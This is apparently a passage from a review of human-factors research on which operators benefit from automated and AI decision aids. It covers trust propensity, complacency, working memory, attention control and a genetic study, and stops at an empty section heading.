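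Carragher and colleagues used the share of baseline errors removed as the measure of gain in most of their analyses. On that measure, the correlation between baseline accuracy and gain weakened from −0.73 to −0.24. But the measure gives odd results when baseline accuracy is near perfect. Someone who goes from 38 right answers out of 40 to 36 has a "gain" of −100%, and someone with a perfect baseline has no score at all. Three participants had perfect baselines, and all three did worse with the aid, so the analyses left out three cases in which the aid may have done harm. A harder task would avoid much of the problem.

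Chance creates another bias. An operator who has an unlucky unaided session will probably do better next time even without an aid, so she will seem to have gained from having one, while an operator who has a lucky session will seem to have gained little. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects of Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation Techniques* illustrates the problem with simulated data for 50 people. If the "before" and "after" scores are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the expected correlation between the baseline and the change is −0.71. Medical researchers have made the same mistake. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable and Subsequent Change Over Time* (2013), many trials seemed to show that blood-pressure drugs worked better in patients with very high pressure, but the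 pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis.

The correlation of −0.73 between baseline and change in the face-matching study therefore needs careful interpretation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after stroke, gives a formula for calculating this kind of correlation from the correlation between the two scores and the ratio of their standard deviations. With Carragher and colleagues' figures (a correlation of 0.37 and standard deviations of 9.5 points alone and 6.9 with the aid), the result is −0.73, so this number adds no information to the other figures. The narrower spread with the aid is more informative, because an aid that helps weak performers most would produce it, although a ceiling on scores would too.

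Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the unaided cases into two sets, using one to judge how good each operator is and comparing the other with the aided cases to calculate the gain. A lucky run in the first set then has no effect on the gain. When Yu and colleagues used the same unaided cases for both purposes, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra gain, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

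That result is hard to reconcile with the model, in which weaker operators gain more if everyone defers equally. Perhaps the better radiologists made better use of the AI. The average gain was also close to zero, which may have left little to predict. Carragher and colleagues used different cases for the unaided and aided phases, but that does not remove the bias if the same unaided score is used both as the baseline and to calculate the gain.

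### What a study needs

To find out who benefits, a study needs an unaided condition with enough cases to provide a separate baseline. The air traffic experiment with 204 students had no such condition. The order of the conditions should also vary, because if everyone works alone first, the effect of the aid can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

The aid also has to fail, preferably more than once or twice per person. Frequent failures give a more reliable score than the single failure in the robotic-arm experiment, but they also teach people to be suspicious, which makes the test less realistic. The two designs may well measure different abilities, so researchers cannot assume that results from one apply to the other.

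Researchers should measure the trait before people use the aid. Of the 30 participants who initially distrusted the face-matching system, 14 said afterwards that they had trusted it to help. If Carragher and colleagues had asked only at the end, they might have mistaken trust that resulted from the gains for their cause.

The sample must also be large enough to detect an interaction between the trait and the condition. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, report that only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. If a trait affects failure performance but not routine performance, detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the trait's effect on failures alone, and it takes more if the trait also has some effect on routine performance. For effects of typical size, Schweizer and Köppel cite estimates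 of 1,024 people when the effect disappears in one condition and 5,575 when it only weakens. These numbers can be much lower if the effect is large or if each person works in every condition.

Smaller studies often leave it unclear whether one group benefits more than another. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), an aid significantly improved detection of dangerous items by novices but not by certified screeners. The direct test of whether novices gained more just missed significance (p = 0.060), although a similar test for locating the items was significant. A sizeable interaction may still exist when a study this small finds none.

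## Trust in automation and complacency

How much operators benefit from an aid depends partly on how often they defer to it. Trust is the obvious explanation for why some defer more than others, and researchers have written several questionnaires to measure it. These questionnaires are fairly good at predicting what people will say about a new system, but much worse at predicting how they will use it.

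### Layers of trust

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the research on what influences trust in automation. Their review covered 101 papers and 127 studies, according to *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019). They divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which may vary with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task and the consequences of an error. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a particular system, first from its reputation and then from using it.

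Suppose two air traffic controllers start work with the same conflict-alert software. One has always liked new technology and the other has been wary of it, so they begin with different levels of dispositional trust. Both may depend on the software more on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning. If the software misses two conflicts in its first month, both will probably trust it less.

Personality may affect behaviour through a series of links. Trust propensity (a person's general tendency to trust automation) should affect what they expect of a new system. That expectation should affect how much they trust the system after some experience, and that trust should affect how much they use it. But propensity and use can be weakly related even if every link is strong. If each of the three links is a correlation of 0.50 and propensity affects use in no other way, propensity and use will correlate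 at 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 0.13. A study would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

Age and experience don't seem to be good substitutes for asking people about their trust. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed simulated collision-avoidance advice to 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of whom had spent more than six years at sea. Trust did not differ significantly by age or sea experience. However, each age group had only 10 to 19 people, and the age difference was close to significant in the busier of two traffic scenes (p = 0.062).

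### The questionnaires

A typical trust propensity questionnaire has six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5 before they first use the system.

The perfect automation schema is the more specific belief that automation performs perfectly or nearly so. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, after observing that people with this belief lost more trust when automation made an error. In 2015 Stephanie Merritt and her colleagues published a questionnaire that divides the schema into two parts. High expectations are beliefs that automation makes accurate decisions. All-or-none thinking is the belief that a system that makes an error must be broken. An engineer who expects very few errors but regards an occasional one as normal would score high on expectations and low on all-or-none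 thinking. In Merritt's data, only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after errors. It isn't clear how separate the two beliefs are, since the estimated correlation between them was 0.05, 0.38 and 0.60 in three samples.

Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to check automation too little. In 1993, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman published the original scale for measuring it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports that they tried the 20-statement scale on 139 undergraduates and then on another 175. One statement is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. The underlying idea was "premature cognitive commitment", meaning that someone who forms a favourable attitude to automation early may not reconsider it later.

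The scale mostly measures whether people like and trust various technologies, some of which have since disappeared. It reveals little about whether they would monitor a machine at work. Merritt led a revision in 2019, with ten new statements and 475 online respondents. The statements fell into two weakly correlated groups (0.14). One group concerned using automation to ease a heavy workload, and the other concerned whether automation is worth monitoring while it runs.

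The same people also said how often they would check a self-driving car, an airliner's autopilot and similar systems if they were very busy. People who considered monitoring a waste of time said they would check less, with a correlation of −0.38. Trust propensity and the 1993 scale were more weakly correlated with intended checking, at −0.15 and −0.08. A person can therefore be enthusiastic about automation and still intend to watch it closely. The correlation of −0.38 is less impressive than it looks, because asking people whether monitoring is worthwhile is close to asking how often they would monitor. The respondents also reported only what they would do, and did not have to monitor anything.

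### From propensity to expectation

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used one experiment to study most of the steps from people's propensity to trust automation to their use of it. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant and three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, but the participants did not know this.

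Participants first answered a propensity questionnaire. Before each task, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next answer right. On each of ten trials per task, they could answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and made a new estimate.

Each point of propensity, on a five-point scale, went with an initial estimate 8.4 points higher out of 100, so two people three points apart would differ by about 25 points in what they expected of the same AI. The difference per point was still 7.3 after the researchers accounted for participants' knowledge of AI and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. Participants made two-thirds of these estimates after seeing the AI do a different task, so the effect of propensity seems to persist after some experience. Optimists' estimates were more accurate for pictures but less accurate for grammar, so propensity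 raised people's expectations without making them generally more accurate.

### What experience changes

People can use the same automated system and still trust it differently, which suggests that experience doesn't simply replace their first expectations. In 2008, Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, rate their trust in an automated aid and decide whether to use it. Students with different personalities perceived the aid's characteristics differently even when those characteristics were constant. These perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the actual characteristics explained.

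That percentage probably exaggerates how much perceptions cause trust. The two questions are so similar that someone who has just rated a machine as competent is likely to say that she trusts it. For anyone who measures trust, a more useful finding is that the same six questions measured disposition before the task and a judgement of the particular machine afterwards. The two scores were also related differently to other variables. This is another reason to measure the trait before people use the aid.

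People are also slow to learn how good a system is. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in a participant's estimate with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They measured how firmly each person held her initial belief by asking how she would revise it if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate to 63%. Participants revised their estimates by only about half as much as the rule requires, so hers would still be above 66%. Someone who starts out too trusting or too sceptical will therefore stay that way for longer than the evidence justifies.

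Beliefs also seemed to carry over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as people failing to start afresh, but it may largely reflect stable differences between optimists and pessimists. When the researchers compared participants only with their own averages, the relationship almost disappeared, although two observations per person are too few for a conclusive test. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence because the experimenters controlled it. Raising that accuracy from 30% to 90% raised the next initial estimate by only about 5 points. So some of the carry-over is probably real, but experience with the previous task explains less of it than the first comparison suggests.

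Some people adjust their trust more than others when a system gets better or worse. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso report an experiment in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than sceptics did when the aid's reliability changed, whether it rose or fell.

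How far trust should fall after an error depends on whether the aid has become less reliable. Trust should fall a good deal if the aid's accuracy has dropped from 95% to 70%, but hardly at all if the aid is as accurate as before and has made one of its occasional mistakes. In work on the perfect automation schema, a large loss of trust after an error looks like an overreaction, but researchers who measure only how far trust falls can't tell a well-calibrated person from one with all-or-none beliefs.

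Pop and colleagues also removed the difference between trusting and sceptical people by changing what participants believed caused the aid's errors. They concluded that attributing errors to something outside the automation helps people understand when it will do well or badly. For example, a screener who learns that an aid makes more errors on cluttered bags can distrust it on those bags and still rely on it for others. If an explanation can do that, the ability to adjust trust depends at least partly on what people know about the system and is not just a fixed trait.

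Trust can also rise without any improvement in performance. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which people solved puzzles with a robot that either offered help and encouragement or only responded when asked. They trusted the encouraging robot more, at least when they and the robot could understand each other, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not reliably differ.

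### From trust to use

The link between trust and use is the one most in doubt. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested it for the US Army with 17 military aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. The aviators performed a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which includes tracking, gauge-monitoring, fuel and radio tasks. In four trials of about five minutes each, they could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on a task dropped too far. The automation was designed to be 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two.

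Aviators with higher trust propensity reported more trust in the automation after using it (p = 0.047). Neither their propensity nor their reported trust predicted the share of time they kept the automation switched on, how often they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted the prompts. Their use of the automation varied much more clearly by task. Aviators switched on the automation for fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25 and for gauge monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported higher workload.

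Ranes and colleagues describe this as a gap between belief and behaviour, and recommend measuring trust through behaviour. Their sample is too small to show that this gap exists. The aviators completed 68 trials, but each had only one propensity score, so a test of the trait has 17 independent cases. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If propensity truly correlated with use at 0.30, the study would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The significant result for reported trust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, just above the threshold. These results rule out a very strong relationship between trust and use, but are compatible with a moderate one.

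In the much larger experiment by Biswas and colleagues, propensity to trust did predict use. People who expected the AI to be accurate let it answer more often. Propensity also predicted delegation among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, so trusting people did not delegate more just because they expected better answers. They may have disliked the work more, or felt more comfortable leaving it to a machine. Self-confidence made people keep more of the questions for themselves.

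The effect of propensity was modest. The researchers' model implies that one more point of propensity would raise the share of questions a person delegates from 50% to about 57% if her belief stays the same, and to about 61% if her initial belief is also 8.4 points higher. The estimate for propensity is also imprecise, and values close to zero would fit the data almost as well. Even with equal beliefs about accuracy, people delegated more on pictures than on grammar, and the difference was as large as the effect of moving from the bottom of the propensity scale to the top. This agrees with the Army study about the importance of the task.

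Different circumstances may explain why the trait was visible in only one of the studies. The online participants made one decision at a time and had little else to consider, while the aviators had four tasks at once, some much easier to hand over than others. Personality makes less difference when the situation pushes everyone in the same direction.

People also do not always adjust their use of automation to how well it performs. In Victor Riley's experiments from the 1990s, summarized by Gawron, students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and they could hand the sorting to automation. About 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period of failure. The aviators in the Army study likewise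 used automation about equally at both levels of accuracy. This was not necessarily a mistake, since automation with 70% accuracy may still have done better than a busy aviator working by hand. A five-minute trial also gave them little chance to notice the difference.

### Complacency in the person and in the situation

Operators who use automation may check it carefully or hardly at all. Lawrence Prinzel, Holly DeVries and two colleagues examined whether personality explains the difference in a NASA study published in 2001. According to Gawron, 40 students did two 40-minute sessions a day apart, in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while watching an automated system for failures. The researchers split the students at the median score on the 1993 complacency-potential scale, and those in the upper half did worse at monitoring. The researchers concluded that personality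 affects who becomes complacent. DeVries (2001) reached the same conclusion in a master's thesis on the same traits, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, but the thesis appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The students with high complacency potential also did worse at manual tracking. If they had neglected the automation to concentrate on their other work, their tracking should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with one on proneness to boredom. These correlations are surprisingly high for a scale about cash machines and automatic landing systems. Perhaps the students in the upper half were less attentive or motivated, and would have done worse at any long, tedious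 task. To show that complacency potential is something more specific, the researchers would have needed to compare the same students' monitoring with and without automation.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency depends on how people divide their attention among competing tasks. An operator tends to favour manual tasks over an automated task that seems to be going well. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. They explained automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice without checking the evidence, in a similar way, because in both cases the operator pays too little attention to information that would reveal the error.

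Experiments that change the situation support this view. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people did tracking and fuel management by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed the same over four half-hour sessions for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. People whose automation was consistent were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* reports the same pattern in 24 non-pilots. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Competing work and consistent automation can therefore produce complacency in people who would otherwise monitor well.

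Eye-tracking evidence also fits the attentional explanation. In a study of air traffic control, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen where the failures appeared. But in other experiments, moving the automated display to the centre of the screen did not stop operators from missing failures, so they can presumably have a gauge in view without giving it much thought.

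If a system almost never fails and the operator has urgent work elsewhere, the best strategy may be to check it only occasionally, even though she will miss some failures through bad luck. Complacency means checking less than the failure rate warrants. To identify it, researchers need to know how much checking would have been right, and they can't learn this from whether somebody missed a failure. Suppose half of a group check 90% of the time, the other half check 50% of the time, and anyone who is checking notices a failure. After a single failure, more than a third of the people who caught it will be from the half that checks less.

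In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, personal characteristics, including personality, act together with workload and the properties of the automation, and experience can strengthen the effect. An operator who skips a check usually suffers no harm, so she learns that she can skip the next one. If the model is right, complacency potential should predict missed failures best when the operator is busy and the automation has worked well for a long time. It should predict little when she has only one task. A high score would then mean that an operator is vulnerable under particular conditions, and a manager could reduce the risk by changing those conditions as well as by choosing different people.

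Avoiding complacency can also have drawbacks. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, found that pilots' confidence in their own ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency but limited how they used automation to manage their workload.

### The level of trust or its calibration

High trust helps an operator with a good aid and hurts her with a bad one, so her level of trust alone cannot predict how much she will benefit. Suppose two people working alone would each be right 60% of the time on both the grammar and picture tasks, and the AI is right 30% of the time on grammar and 90% on pictures. The first person delegates half of the questions on each task, so she loses 15 percentage points on grammar and gains 15 on pictures, for no overall benefit. The second delegates 20% of the grammar questions and 80% of the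 picture questions, so he loses 6 points on grammar and gains 24 on pictures, for an average benefit of 9 points. Both delegate half of the questions overall, and they might well get the same score on a questionnaire about their general level of trust.

The level of trust is more informative when the aid's quality is known and stable. For instance, people who trusted the accurate face-matching software that Carragher and colleagues tested gained more overall but seemed to do worse when it erred. An employer who cares only about performance when the aid fails might therefore prefer less trusting operators, but would have to accept somewhat worse routine performance.

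Calibration of trust should predict overall benefit better than level of trust does, whether across systems or with one system whose quality changes. This is partly true by definition, because someone whose use of an aid follows its accuracy will avoid its worst errors and use its strengths. Calibration has not yet been shown to be a stable characteristic that can be measured in advance. None of these experiments compared level and calibration as predictors of the same people's later performance. Pop and colleagues measured whether trust followed the aid's reliability, but not whether people with better-calibrated trust found more weapons.

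The calibration of trust is also harder to measure than its level. A person's average trust may match a system's average accuracy even if she trusts it equally on cases it handles well and cases it handles badly. A questionnaire given before she uses the system can measure her expectations, but not how she will respond to evidence. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the system's accuracy while she works with it, and record how often she checks it and which recommendations she accepts. They would also need to have her do other tasks at the same time, since an operator who calibrates her trust well when she has time to think may stop checking when she is busy.

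## Working memory, attention control and the genetic studies

To check an aid's advice, an operator has to keep the recommendation in mind while comparing it with the raw evidence. Suppose that software in a command-and-control task recommends sending artillery unit A3 against enemy E2 because they are the closest pair. The operator has to estimate the distance between them on the map and remember it while she judges the other pairs, all within about ten seconds. If she has forgotten the first distance by the time she reaches the third pair, she can't tell which is shorter, and she may as well accept the recommendation.

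If this is how checking works, working memory capacity should matter little when a decision aid is right and most when it is wrong. With an aid that only lists the distances, the operator still has to compare them every time, so people with low capacity should do somewhat worse even when all the information is correct.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2017) tested people with several degrees of automation that was sometimes wrong. A higher degree of automation helped more when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong, especially to people with lower working memory capacity. Parasuraman and Wickens's account implies this interaction between a trait and the kind of automation.

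People with lower capacity also trusted the automation more. This could be sensible, since someone who is less accurate alone has more to gain by deferring. But someone who can't compare the advice with the evidence will overlook many of the aid's errors and so think it is better than it is. Either would explain the correlation, but only the second involves poor calibration. If the second is right, a trust questionnaire and a memory test partly measure the same weakness, so using both would improve prediction less than their separate correlations suggest.

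Some of the same researchers found similar evidence in a later experiment. In *A New Look at the Relationship Between Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, Textor, Pak and colleagues (2026) had people do a targeting task by hand, with information automation, or with decision automation. They concluded that decision automation supported working memory only when the automation was correct.

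### Older adults

There is only poor evidence that older people have particular trouble with wrong advice, which would be expected because working memory capacity declines with age. Pak and colleagues (2017) tested older adults and found almost the reverse of the predicted pattern. Those with higher capacity did better when the automation was right, but everyone did badly when it was wrong, whatever their capacity. A higher degree of automation did not make the failures worse. A memory test can't distinguish between people on failures that nearly all of them miss, so this result may reflect the difficulty of the failures more than the role of memory.

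Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, compared 40 students with 42 older people, whose average age was 70. Participants searched a map for the closest pair of friendly and enemy units while watching for a particular call sign on another part of the screen. An information aid listed the distances for all nine possible pairs, and a decision aid listed the three shortest, starting with the shortest. Each aid gave wrong distances on 20% of trials. Leidheiser measured working memory capacity with the operation span test, in which people solve simple sums while remembering a series of letters. The students averaged 38 out of 75 and the older people 23.

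Despite that difference, the two groups were about equally accurate when the aid was wrong. Both chose the right pair 44% of the time with the decision aid. With the information aid, the students did so 40% of the time and the older people 39%. But the older people had 20 seconds for each trial and the students had 10. The extra time may well have made up for the older people's lower capacity. If so, the comparison mainly shows that people with poor memories can check advice if they have enough time.

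Among the older people, capacity explained 18% of the variation in accuracy with the information aid (a correlation of about 0.43) and 11% with the decision aid (about 0.34). Leidheiser took the difference as confirmation that the information aid demanded more memory, as the mechanism predicts, but a gap that small could easily arise by chance with 42 people. Among the students, capacity did not reliably predict accuracy with either aid.

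In the two age groups combined, capacity did not predict complacency with the decision aid. Leidheiser inferred complacency from how much each person's accuracy and speed differed between right and wrong advice. After an adjustment for age, capacity explained only about 1% of the variation in this score. The null result is weak evidence against the mechanism because the score, like a gain, subtracts one noisy measure from another, and it relied on 16 trials with wrong advice per person. The result also may not be independent of that of Pak and colleagues, because the thesis came from Pak's laboratory at about the same time and the two studies may share participants.

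Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, suspected that people in the experiment by Pak and colleagues could recover too easily from the automation's errors. The workload was always low, the most advanced automation still left much of the decision to the person, and the military setting was unfamiliar to most civilians. Textor used a taxi-dispatching task instead, added a higher degree of decision automation and varied the workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about as much in older people as in younger ones, and only when the workload was low. A heavy workload seems unlikely to protect anyone from bad advice, but busy people may have followed good advice less closely too, which would shrink the difference in accuracy between trials with right and wrong advice.

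Age is a crude substitute for a memory test because older and younger people also differ in speed, experience and caution. The effects of some of these differences may cancel out.

### Attention control as a rival explanation

Operation span measures both how many letters a person can store and how well they can keep their attention on those letters while doing sums. A low score can therefore reflect a weakness in either. In *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors*, Pak, McLaughlin and Engle (2023) argue that this mixture makes correlations between working memory tests and performance at work hard to interpret. They think attention control, the ability to keep attention on a goal and resist distraction, may predict complex performance better.

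The distinction matters for design. Designers can help operators who can't store enough by putting the evidence next to the recommendation so that they don't have to remember it, but more information on the screen may not help operators who can't control their attention. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes an experiment in which software recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission and showed none, some or much of the basis for its advice. More information helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but it did not help people with lower attention control. The attention explanation predicts this result, although reading and understanding the extra information also takes memory.

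Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, review the wider evidence and conclude that much of what working memory tests predict is due to attention control. In one line of research, people were told to listen to one voice and ignore another, and those with low working memory scores were more likely to notice their own name in the ignored voice. When people were told to monitor both voices, those with high scores were more likely to notice it. The ability to direct attention according to the goal explains this reversal more easily than greater storage capacity does.

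This suggests that good attention control could help or hurt someone who supervises automation. It should help an operator catch a fault if she regards the automated gauges as part of her job, but it may help her ignore them if she thinks her job is the tracking task. Temporary states also have an effect. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, found that people took over from unreliable automation better in a stable mode of control, which shields the current task from distraction, than in a flexible one.

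Some researchers do not accept that storage is secondary. Lee and Engle discuss several studies in which storage predicted reasoning and tests of attention added little to the prediction. They reply that the attention tests were too narrow, and that the supposed tests of storage required people to process information as well as hold it. The first reply is reasonable, but the second makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any memory test that predicts reasoning will involve some processing and so can be counted as evidence for the attention theory. Engle also developed that theory and helped produce much of the evidence for it.

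### Which test predicts better with automation

Textor's (2023) doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, compared working memory and attention control in people using automation. In the first study, working memory was positively related to accuracy with information automation but not with decision automation. Textor explains this by arguing that high-level automation disproportionately helped people with lower attention control. Moving from working memory to attention control makes the result harder to interpret, but the general pattern is plausible, since a decision aid takes over the work that these people find hardest. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, found that people low in attention control also preferred higher levels of automation.

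That seems to conflict with the 2026 article, in which Textor, Pak and colleagues found that attention control predicted performance at every level of automation, including none. Both can be true if decision automation narrows the performance gap between people with good and poor attention control but doesn't close it. To test this, researchers would have to directly compare how strongly attention control predicts performance under each kind of automation.

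In the second study of the dissertation, Textor first predicted accuracy from working memory scores alone, then added attention control, which improved the prediction in most conditions. This common way of comparing predictors favors the more reliable test. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, which correlates at 0.40 with performance, but the first test has a reliability of 0.6 and the second 0.9. The first test alone explains 9.6% of the variation in performance. Adding the second raises this to 14.6%, although it measures nothing new. If the second test is used first, adding the first explains only another 0.2 percentage points.

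Differences in test reliability may have distorted comparisons between working memory and attention control. According to Lee and Engle, researchers kept using working memory tests partly because the older tests of attention control were unreliable. Working memory could have looked more important then only because of those unreliable tests, and attention control could look more important now if its newer tests are better. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving several tests of each ability and analysing what the tests of each ability have in common, as Lee and Engle recommend.

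Ability may matter more when failures come in a series. In Jipp's *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions, and some of them faced a second failure after the first. People responded more slowly to the second failure, a delay called cognitive lock-up. Those who did better on standardized tests of working memory and sustained attention responded faster, and their advantage was small at the first failure but larger at the second. This makes sense, because the second failure arrives while the operator is still thinking about the first, and she has to notice it and decide which to deal with. Jipp's results don't settle which ability is more basic, but they suggest that experiments with a single failure, such as the one with the robotic arm, understate how much these abilities matter when one fault leads to another.

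### Tests of attention and questionnaires about it

Some researchers measure attention control by asking people how well they can concentrate or switch between tasks. In 2009, Jessie Chen and Peter Terrence used this kind of measure in a simulation where each participant was both gunner and robot operator. An imperfect aid alerted them to targets for the gun. People who rated their attention control highly did worse when the aid was prone to false alarms, and people who gave themselves low ratings did worse when it was prone to misses.

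The difference between compliance and reliance may explain this. People who feel able to manage on their own may soon stop responding to an aid that keeps raising false alarms, and so ignore some real ones. Those who feel easily overwhelmed may rely on the aid's silence and stop looking for targets themselves, which does little harm until the aid misses one. If this is right, neither group is better with automation in general, and which group does better with a given system depends on where the designer set the alarm threshold.

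Chen and Terrence's result may have more to do with confidence than with ability. A person can wrongly believe that she concentrates well, and that confidence would make her dismiss an aid. So the result shouldn't count for or against the studies that used performance tests until someone has given both kinds of measure to the same people. Leidheiser's data show that questionnaire scores and behavior can differ. Age explained 15.5% of the variation in scores on the complacency-potential questionnaire, with older people scoring higher, but less than 1% of the variation in complacency during the task.

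### Cognitive ability and changes in trust

Working memory and attention control seem to have different relationships with trust, which is unexpected if working memory tests mostly measure attention control. Rovira and colleagues found more trust among people with lower working memory capacity, whereas Ku (2024), in *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, found more initial trust among people with better attention control. *Paying Attention to Trust*, an exploratory study, also reports a correlation between attention control and trust propensity. Perhaps people who concentrate well expect more of machines at first, and people with poor working memory lose less of their trust later because they notice fewer mistakes, but nobody has shown this.

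Ku also examined how trust changes when automation fails and then recovers. In *Cognitive abilities and trust calibration*, by Ku, McLaughlin and colleagues, 111 people did arithmetic while monitoring an automated memory aid that was always right at first, then right 65% of the time, and then always right again. Trust fell by similar amounts in people of different abilities, but it recovered more in those with better working memory or fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. People with lower scores could therefore continue to distrust an aid that had become reliable again. People with higher working memory scores also tended to think about automation in less all-or-none terms, which may partly explain why their trust recovered more.

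The finding about memory is fragile, because fluid intelligence predicted the recovery of trust and working memory did not in Ku's thesis, which had a similar design and may have used some of the same data. Fluid intelligence also predicted how 398 undergraduates used a chatbot in Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues' *When do students seek AI help?* (2026). On each of 30 quiz questions, the students could answer alone, consult the chatbot or submit an answer it had generated. Those with higher fluid intelligence consulted it more often but let it answer for them less often. So they weren't simply more sceptical of AI, and counting only how often people used it would not have revealed the difference.

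### The DBH gene and wrong advice

The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in working memory, depends on the chemical messengers dopamine and norepinephrine. The enzyme dopamine beta hydroxylase (DBH) converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and differences in its activity are largely genetic. In their 2012 study, Parasuraman and colleagues expected people with low DBH activity, who should have more dopamine relative to norepinephrine, to cope better with wrong advice.

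They examined two places in the DBH gene in 795 people. Variation at one is associated with a roughly tenfold difference in enzyme activity in the blood, and variation at the other with a threefold difference. From these people, they chose 50 with two copies of the low-activity variant at both places and 50 with two copies of the high-activity variant at both. The average age of each group was 20.7.

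All 100 participants did a command-and-control task in which they had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and match it with a friendly one. They made 50 decisions alone, 50 with an aid that was always right and 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The researchers told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Before deciding, participants could click a button to see the distances on which the aid based its recommendation. The table shows how often each group chose correctly.

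| Condition | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| The same aid, when right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| The same aid, when wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

When the advice was right, the groups were equally accurate and clicked the button about equally rarely. When it was wrong, the low-enzyme group was 11 points more accurate, decided slightly faster and clicked more than twice as often. Participants could not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so they presumably glanced at the map first and clicked when something looked odd. If so, the groups differed in how often they noticed a problem rather than in a general habit of checking. That fits the idea that catching an error depends on mentally comparing the advice with the evidence.

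The low-enzyme group was more accurate with wrong advice than with no advice, but the wrong advice is unlikely to have helped them. Two likely reasons are practice, since everyone did the unaided trials first, and the distances shown by the button. The same problem affects every comparison between aided and unaided work in this experiment.

With that caution, the imperfect aid raised accuracy by 6.0 points in the low-enzyme group and 5.1 in the high-enzyme group. The perfect aid raised it by 10.1 and 11.1 points respectively. The difference in how the groups responded to the three main conditions was far from significant (F = 0.92). Based on the spread of the scores, the 0.9-point difference between the groups' gains from the imperfect aid has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

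These results are compatible with the 11-point difference on wrong advice because the aid was wrong on only one trial in five. An 11-point difference on those trials adds about 2 points to overall accuracy, and the low-enzyme group already had part of its lead without the aid. If the aid erred once in a hundred cases, the same difference would add about a tenth of a point. The study therefore provides evidence about who copes when the aid fails, but little about who gains more from it on average.

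### Problems with the published figures

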